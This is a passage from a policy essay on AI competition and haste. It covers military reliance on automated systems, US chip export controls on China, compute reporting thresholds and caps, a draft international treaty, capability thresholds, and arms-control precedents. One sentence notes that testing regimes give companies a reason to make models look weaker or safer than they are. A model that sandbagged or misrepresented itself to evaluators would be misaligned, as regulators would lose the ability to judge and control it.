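| What the crew did | Trusted a wrong identification | Misread or overlooked correct information |
| Deaths | 3 | 290 |

The two services used similar systems in different ways, which supports CSET's conclusion that doctrine and training influence how far people trust a machine. The comparison cannot show which doctrine is safer, because the incidents happened 15 years apart in different wars, and a fair comparison would also need to count every time each system worked. The 1991 Navy manual came after the *Vincennes* disaster and may reflect lessons from it, but under that manual, sailors were still to assume that an unidentified contact was hostile if time was short.

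*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the armed forces bought and developed software can also explain both disasters. On the *Vincennes*, for instance, the large screens did not show an aircraft's altitude, so sailors had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Better design might have kept them from misjudging this, without any change in doctrine.

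*Machine Failing* also describes an earlier Patriot failure that weakens the case for learning quickly in the field. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its computer had been running for so long that it could no longer track missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

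The crews' confidence in 2003 also rested on an inflated record from Patriot's early use in combat, which had led the Army to trust the system too much. In 1992 congressional auditors found the strongest evidence that a warhead had been destroyed in only about 9 per cent of its Gulf War engagements.

### How slowly armed forces adopt AI

An official order for speed may have little effect on a large bureaucracy. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the effect of a new technology depends less on the technology than on how organisations use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, as the world's best battleship navy, at first used carriers mainly to launch aircraft that spotted targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used them as mobile airfields,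 which transformed war at sea.

Horowitz explains how quickly armed forces adopt an innovation by how much it costs and how much it disrupts their organisation. An innovation spreads more slowly if it changes what an armed force considers its main task, or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. By this reasoning, AI that sorts drone video should spread faster than AI that replaces pilots. Leading armed forces often struggle most to adopt disruptive innovations, because it is hard to argue for disruption when they already believe they are ahead.

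More recent evidence comes from the Pentagon's approval process. Software needs a security approval, called an Authorization to Operate, before it can run on a government network. In its work on cybersecurity, CSET describes this process as still a major barrier to fast delivery after decades of attempted reform. Hegseth told officials to accept one another's approvals more readily, which would save time without necessarily reducing security. Skipping a test is different from removing a duplicate form, but he lists both testing and approvals as blockers.

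Budgets also suggest a contest to adopt AI more than an all-out arms race, as Scharre argues. He used an estimate that put AI research at about 0.7 per cent of American defence spending in 2020. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, or 1.4 per cent of its $961.6 billion total. Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other crewless vehicles, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing, but both show that AI was a small part of the budget in those years.

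Armed forces can adopt AI hastily even on a small budget, because commercial software is cheap compared with ships and aircraft. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which together came to less than 0.1 per cent of its 2026 budget request. An armed force can give millions of people access to a language model for less than the price of a warship, long before it has changed how it trains its people or tests its systems.

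How much armed forces gain by adopting AI first depends on where the AI comes from. Horowitz expects commercial AI to spread quickly between countries, which would make early leads short, and systems from secret military research to be harder to copy. Hegseth's 30-day rule concerns models that companies have already released to the public, so rivals may be able to buy, copy or imitate them. Any lasting advantage would have to come from using the models better. Practice and training could help with that, but so could testing the models so that commanders know when they are likely to be wrong.

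## Restrictions on compute

A government can count chips far more easily than it can check a rival's intentions or a company's launch plans. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only a Dutch company can build. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this narrow supply chain gives efforts to restrain AI significant leverage.

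Governments can use that leverage in different ways. Export controls deny chips to a rival while the country that imposes them keeps building. Reporting thresholds require developers to tell a government about large training runs but let the runs go ahead. Compute caps forbid training above a certain size and apply to every party, including the leader. The table gives the likely effects of each measure on the four drivers of haste.

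| Driver | Export controls | Reporting thresholds | Mutual compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability advances | Slow large training runs in the target country, but push its developers to do more with fewer chips | Leave alone | Weaken, until better algorithms make up for the missing compute |
| Beliefs about rivals | Weaken fear in the leading country, strengthen it in the target | Leave alone, unless rivals can see the reports | Weaken, if each side can check the other |
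| Incentives inside organisations | Leave competition among the leader's own companies alone; give the target's chipmakers a protected market | Weaken slightly, by giving safety staff a legal duty to cite | Weaken the scramble for chips; leave debts and investors in place |
| Doctrine | Strengthen on both sides | Leave alone | Leave alone, unless governments also rewrite it |

### American chip controls, 2022 to 2026

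In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) gives the official purpose as holding back China's military modernisation.

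The first rules covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, called H800s, to train the model it built R1 on. In October 2023 the department replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density, roughly the computing power per area of chip. It also extended licence requirements to more than 40 countries to stop companies from passing chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has plenty of memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

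The Trump administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let Nvidia sell it there again. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and were discouraging companies from buying it.

The H200 went through a similar reversal. It is a more powerful chip, though Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts it about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and a formal rule followed in January. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), outside testers in the United States had to check the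 chips, China could receive at most half as many as American customers, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips bound for China.

This time China was the first to restrict purchases, limiting them in January to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that one person told Reuters the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". In March, China allowed imports, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies pulled back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

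In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but gave no reason. According to Financial Express, the company had sold $2.4 billion of them and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

The controls covered shipments, so Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's newest chips could still rent time on them in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

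On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, except those to American companies that meet reporting requirements.

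The limit hinders frontier training but still leaves room to train a model like DeepSeek's R1. 750 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take about four months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train R1. They would need more than 40 years for the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a large American model of 2025.

Chinese AI companies tried to secure foreign data-centre capacity before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The expected control itself caused haste. An earlier American rule, published by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have had a similar effect on countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo. It capped the total computing power each could import. Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned in *Navigating New US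 AI Controls* (2025) that this had "started a race" between importers in each country for shares of the quota. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never had been money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best American models because it was trained with less compute. A month later Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research on the next generation, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers.

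Chinese companies' orders support the complaint about chips, though a company that has fallen behind might make it in any case. BGR reports that Chinese companies ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Buyers who feared another ban probably inflated some of these orders. At the same price, the $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter would amount to about 90,000 chips.

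The controls have had a less obvious effect on the models. Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's measure, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. The gap that Abiri reports narrowed from 9 to 2 per cent in 2024 and early 2025, after the United States had tightened its controls. In November 2026 Amodei said the American lead was at times six to twelve months, according to the Spanish-language site Diario TI. So the lead has lasted, but it has not grown steadily as the controls became stricter.

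The American lead over China in AI is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and that this should give it a lead of one to two years. But American compute is divided among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers, so no single model benefits from the whole advantage. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, learn from published research and train on the answers of American models.

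Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so none of this shows that they failed. Chips bought before a ban stay in use for years, and DeepSeek bought its H800s legally. The best evidence that the controls work is that the people running Chinese laboratories complain about them. However, DeepSeek's R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1, more than two years into the controls, which is the best evidence against a large effect.

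China has meanwhile spent heavily on making its own chips. In May 2024 it set up a state investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry, roughly as large as its two predecessors combined. BGR cites a Financial Times report from August 2025 that Chinese chipmakers aimed to triple their output in 2026. Huawei's best AI chip is still slower than Nvidia's, but *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* (Tom's Hardware) describes it as increasingly serviceable. China set up the first of the three funds in 2014, eight years before the controls, so the controls can at most have sped up an existing policy.

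The H200 episode was a rough test of how much American restrictions drove China's push for self-reliance. When the United States offered better chips, Chinese officials rationed the imports and pressed companies to buy domestic ones. If the restrictions were the main reason for the push, the offer should have weakened it. Officials may have wanted self-reliance all along. Or four years of changing American rules, including two reversals over the H20 within four months, may have taught them that Washington could cut off any supply at short notice. In that case, the controls strengthened the policy, and lifting them came too late to weaken it.

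### A lead for safety or a sign of hostility

Supporters of the controls think they make it easier to be cautious. Amodei, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible because a larger lead gives them "breathing room" to slow down. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) treats access to chips as the most important ingredient in developing AI, and therefore as the way to keep that lead.

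Cheaper training weakens this argument less than it might seem to. After DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important. Developers tend to spend what they save on training a more capable model. If both countries make the same efficiency improvements, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute.

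Astral Codex Ten estimates how much safety measures would reduce such an advantage. Current and likely safety laws might add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. If a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, a 2 per cent reduction would shorten that lead by only three to six days. Extra testing would have a larger effect, since a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he believes it is larger than Amodei does.

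The closest rivals of the leading American AI companies are other American companies. They overtake one another on Epoch's index, where the typical lead is seven weeks, and export controls on chips to China do nothing to lengthen it. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing from months to days while the controls were in force and the United States was ahead of China. The American government may not accept a slowdown without a lead over China, but that lead has not been enough to make companies test for longer.

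In China the same controls look like an attempt to keep the country down. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan for a slowdown an effort "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States announced its rule on rented chips three days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. A Chinese official who already suspected that America wanted permanent dominance could find support for that view in both Sullivan's speech and the rules.

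The controls also give some companies a reason to want the competition to continue. Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would rather buy from Nvidia, and state money to serve them. In the United States, Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell to China again. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials came to support sales of the H200 partly to slow China's progress towards independence in chips. Trump's adviser David Sacks also argued that Chinese companies dependent on American hardware would put less effort into replacing it, and Beijing evidently saw that dependence as a risk.

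Export controls can calm officials in Washington while alarming those in Beijing, and they give companies in California little reason to change. Their effect on safety testing in China is unknown. A shortage of chips may leave a laboratory with few to spare for safety tests after serving its customers, but it may also lead the laboratory to train fewer large models, which would leave it with fewer to test.

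### Reporting thresholds

Governments use reporting thresholds to decide which developers to scrutinise, based on the size of their training runs. The Biden executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025 required American companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Neither measure limited how large a model a company could train or how soon it could train the next one.

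LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise measure of risk and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Regulators can apply this filter before training starts, when they cannot yet test what the model can do. It also exempts university laboratories from paperwork meant for companies such as OpenAI.

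Anthropic proposed narrower rules in June 2026. They would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Thresholds of this kind do little to reduce the pressures that cause haste. A company that plans to launch a model in May can still do so after filing its report. But the duty to evaluate a model can strengthen the position of employees who want more time, since skipping the work would now break the law. Reports could also reduce fear of rivals, but only if the rivals can read and believe them. The Chinese government learns nothing from a confidential letter to the US Commerce Department. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown between two companies can depend on each seeing the other's internal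 progress soon enough, so a system of shared reports would do more than the existing national ones.

### How much progress a cap leaves open

A cap goes further and forbids training runs above a certain size. It would also make the most expensive part of the competition pointless, since no company would need to outbid another for chips to train a model above that size.

Developers could still improve their algorithms. Effective compute measures the two together: it is the amount of compute a developer would need to get the same result with the algorithms of some starting date. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a developer using the permitted compute C has effective compute of C × gᵗ after t years. It doubles every

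12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

With g = 3, that is every 7.6 months, and with g = 6, every 4.6 months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute doubles every | Growth in three years under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 20.5 months | 3.4-fold |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 27-fold |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 216-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold |

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected cover this whole range. The most common figure, threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They studied pretraining, so their estimate leaves out the gains from reasoning models.

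Even so, a cap would slow progress considerably. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, doubling about every 3.3 months. A cap that ended the growth in compute would lengthen the doubling time to 7.6 months.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to the rate under a cap. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and some of the known gains appear only in very large models, so a limit on large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress too. But it would also send more money and talent into algorithms, because nothing else would give a developer an advantage in training. The naval treaties between the world wars similarly shifted effort to types of ship they did not limit. Under a cap on training, developers could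 still let finished models work longer on each problem or run more copies at once.

A compute cap could make rivals' progress harder to see by shifting competition from data centres, which satellites can photograph, to algorithms, which they can't. It would also hold developers closer together in capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to a smaller µ and gives developers more reason to cut safety.

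*Keep the Future Human* proposes letting an international agency lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually to keep effective compute constant. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 10²³ after two years and 10²² after four. Each cut would bring smaller and cheaper computers under supervision.

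### The MIRI draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide cap that drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI could end humanity. It contains a draft text with a commentary on each article.

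The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council could act only when both agreed. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would need the council's approval to last more than thirty days.

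| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Linking chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

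These limits are well below current practice. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum for a new model. People could keep using R1 and other existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system.

The rule on clusters is meant to make illegal training on unmonitored chips too slow to be worth trying. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their theoretical speed, they would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about five months to reach the lower limit of 10²³, which applies to further training of existing models. Someone with such a cluster could therefore break the lower limit without using a monitored building, though one small cluster could not catch up with the frontier.

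To verify compliance, governments would first locate existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, intelligence, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, which is easier because so few companies make them. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Devices built into the chips could later take over some of this work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no such device is yet reliable enough for a treaty, which is a good reason to start with inspectors.

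Scher and colleagues do not think a cap would be enough. With efficiency tripling each year, the size of cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and eventually to home computers. A sudden discovery could shrink it faster. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different kind of AI might need few specialised chips. So the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or help people evade the inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also by MIRI's team, examines how to check such a ban but leaves open exactly which research a treaty should forbid.

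With both parts in force, the agreement would directly limit capability advances by blocking both larger runs and new methods. It would reduce fear of a rival only as far as each side trusted the inspections. The American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of hiding chips, which is why the draft requires finding existing ones instead of relying on voluntary declarations. A cap can leave both sides wanting to build more, as it does in Richardson's equations, so the inspections would have to last as long as the cap.

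If nobody were allowed to train a newer frontier model, customers could not leave for one, so a company would lose much of its reason to hurry a release. Some commercial pressure would remain, because Anthropic would still owe most of the $895 billion it has promised for computing, and its investors paid for growth that depended on better models. Those investors, and investors in other AI companies, would have a strong interest in getting the limits raised.

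Doctrine is the largest obstacle to an agreement, because a government that has announced a race for global dominance would have to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues list losing that lead among the drawbacks, along with lost benefits from AI, possible leaks of secrets to inspectors and new powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They accept that neither the United States nor China was ready to sign in 2025, and suggest building confidence with smaller steps first. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

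They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, until researchers have a record of reliably solving alignment problems. Whether such a halt is justified depends mainly on how likely disaster is without it. They argue that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that careful companies can keep the risk very low would reach a different conclusion.

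### Amodei's case for capability thresholds

In November 2026 Amodei proposed limiting what models can do rather than how much compute goes into them. Regulators would block the training or deployment of a model above a certain capability level unless safety had improved to match, Diario TI reports. An expert agency would set the levels, and Amodei did not suggest any values. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also defines pacing by capability, as controlling when AI systems above a specified level appear in a given country.

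One reason for this preference is that compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would start with a compute threshold and later move to a capability threshold, because the company expects dangerous models to need less compute over time. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2029 may be able to do things that no model trained with that much compute can do now, and a rule based on capability would still apply to it.

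Amodei also wants development to continue. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. A compute cap holds everyone at the same level however much safety improves. A capability threshold would let a company go further once it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. It is the only restriction discussed here that would give a company in a hurry a commercial reason to invest in safety.

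A third consideration is that capping only American companies would give up the lead over China that Amodei wants to protect. He also thinks governments are unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause. His plan would begin with a law for frontier companies in the United States, alongside stricter export controls.

Capability, however, is much harder to measure than compute. A company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it begins, but often learns only afterwards what the model can do. Scher and colleagues regard that as too late. Once a dangerous model exists, thieves could steal it or its owner could use it to find better algorithms, so a government would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Judgments about capability can also be uncertain. METR's measurement, for example, fell close to Anthropic's threshold for research speed,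 with a wide margin of error.

If an agency relied on tests, companies would also have a reason to make their models look weaker or safer than they are. Inspectors from a rival country would need access to the model itself, which its owner would be much less willing to share than a count of its chips. A capability threshold therefore suits a national law better than a treaty between governments that distrust each other. A law could use compute to decide which models to test, as Anthropic's framework does, and use the results to decide whether training may continue.

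## Restrictions on specific techniques

A law can also forbid one method, such as letting a new model help train its successor, without capping compute or general capability. Developers can accept such a ban more easily than a cap because they can still compete in every other way. But they can also shift the same effort to the nearest method the rule allows. This has happened several times in arms control.

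### Gas, cruisers and multiple warheads

At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, opposed the ban partly because no such shell existed yet and he thought nobody could judge a weapon before it did. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry more than 150 tonnes of chlorine towards the Allied trenches. Germany had accepted the ban but could claim to have kept its word because a cylinder is not a projectile, although a separate Hague rule prohibited poison in general.

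Germany probably chose cylinders mainly for practical reasons, not because of the wording of the 1899 declaration. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the work, knew that Germany was short of shells and that the shells of the time held too little gas to form a dense cloud. Still, the loophole made the first chlorine attack easier to excuse. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos five months later, and by 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells, which the declaration plainly banned.

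The Washington Naval Treaty worked much better. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships, allowing 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. They also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. They limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster type of ship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on numbers. The leading navies soon began building cruisers up to the permitted size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on how many each navy could have, and the London treaty of 1930 allowed 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan and the United States then designed large "light" cruisers, each with fifteen guns of about six inches, which the new limits on heavy cruisers did not cover.

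Even so, cruisers replaced only part of what the navies had given up, because a 10,000-ton cruiser could not fight a 35,000-ton battleship. The battleship race largely stopped for more than a decade, and the remaining rivalry cost less.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, an interim agreement that froze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Since 1970 the United States had been deploying multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. It eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. Those 1,046 launchers could then hit about 6,600 targets. The Soviet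 Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and later fitted up to ten warheads on its largest missile.

MIRVs predated SALT I, but the agreement left them as the obvious way to keep building. Technology, organisational interests, doctrine and fear of a rival all favoured MIRVs. Ted Greenwood's history *Making the MIRV* (1975) describes a programme that appealed to everyone who had a say in it. Engineers already had devices for releasing several satellites from one rocket. The Air Force wanted to threaten more Soviet military targets. McNamara, the defence secretary, could refuse its requests for more missiles by pointing to the extra warheads. Officials also feared that the Soviet Union would build a missile defence, which more warheads could overwhelm.

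The two countries then removed one of those reasons by signing a treaty, on the same day as SALT I, that limited each side to two small missile-defence sites. The United States continued to install MIRVs anyway. It could justify this as a guard against Soviet cheating, but by then the production lines were running and the services had built their plans around the new warheads.

Both governments had discussed banning MIRVs in 1970. The American proposal would have banned tests and deployment and required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing. The Americans had already tested MIRVs and the Soviets had not, so each side proposed the ban that suited its position. A ban was also easier to verify before testing than afterwards, because radar could track a test flight but a satellite could not count the warheads on a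 missile in its silo. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy in the talks, later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. Within a few years, American analysts worried that the larger Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had been advertising a portable one that year, and the United States cancelled a similar weapon as the talks were ending. More than 100 states have since joined the protocol, and no army is known to have routinely blinded its enemies with lasers.

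Armies gave up very little under the protocol banning blinding laser weapons, because a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot at him instead. The protocol also let armies keep using lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily. Many governments were glad to protect their own soldiers from a weapon that would leave thousands of young veterans blind.

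The ban prevented a cruel weapon from spreading, but there is little reason to think it made any army hurry less. A ban can hold because few people want what it forbids, in which case it does little to reduce competitive pressure. Battleships are the more encouraging precedent for AI, because navies stopped building them despite believing that battleships decided wars.

### When a technique ban reduces haste

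Banning a technique can reduce haste only if the technique is a source of the advantage that competitors are hurrying to get. The substitutes also have to be poor, or competitors will hurry to develop those instead. Finally, each side has to be able to detect a breach early enough to respond, or fear of secret cheating will replace the fear of falling behind.

These conditions pull against each other. Suppose that a forbidden technique is worth v to a competitor, and the best legal substitute is worth s. The ban removes v − s of the reason to hurry, but a competitor that cheats without getting caught gains the same amount. If getting caught costs c, perhaps because everyone else abandons the ban, then cheating does not pay as long as the chance of detection is above:

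(v − s) / (v − s + c)

With v = 10, s = 8 and c = 10, the ban removes 2 units of pressure and needs a 17 per cent chance of detection. If the substitute is worth 2 instead of 8, the ban removes 8 units but needs a 44 per cent chance. A ban that reduces haste more therefore needs better inspection.

The Washington treaty could limit battleships because they take years to build and are hard to hide. SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but much of the advantage lay in the warheads. The Hague declaration banned one way of delivering gas before anyone knew which way would work. People who write rules for AI face the same problem because they have to describe methods that developers may replace within a year.

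### Limits on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, under the convention that also covers blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban those that behave unpredictably or are designed to attack people, and to restrict the rest. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to continue this work, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons.

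Autonomy brings a military advantage because it speeds up decisions and lets a drone keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link. Jamming in Ukraine has led both armies to add software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight. A ban on such autonomy would therefore remove a real reason to hurry if armies obeyed it.

But the substitutes are very good. An army could have a person approve every target within a second or two, which would satisfy many definitions of human control and preserve most of the speed. Breaches would also be hard to detect. An inspector examining a Patriot or Aegis system outside combat could not tell whether its crew would leave it on automatic in a battle, and a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

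Narrower limits have better prospects. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check the other's compliance, but neither seems to want a machine to make that decision, so neither has much reason to cheat. Like the blinding-laser protocol, the agreement may prevent something terrible without slowing the adoption of AI for other uses.

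### OpenAI's capability tiers

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people could monitor what the model was doing.

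This is a limit on results more than on a technique, but its measure covers only one stage of development. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text during and after pretraining. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the fragment that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower number means better predictions. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 50 per cent would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

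The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published its figures earlier that month in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text is OpenAI's internal computer code. The last column below gives each figure as a typical probability, again assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
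| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks these changes in score may get even smaller as models approach the best possible score, which is unknown. A regulator would have to set thresholds in hundredths of a unit without knowing which abilities models would gain after crossing them.

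Perplexity has a practical advantage over most capability tests, because a developer can watch it fall during training and stop at an agreed value. Scher and colleagues' worry that a company learns what a model can do only after building it would then matter less.

However, a perplexity limit would leave developers another good way to improve their models. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the method behind o1 and its successors, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If the industry had agreed in 2023 never to go below GPT-4's score, the agreement would have allowed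 most of the progress of the next three years.

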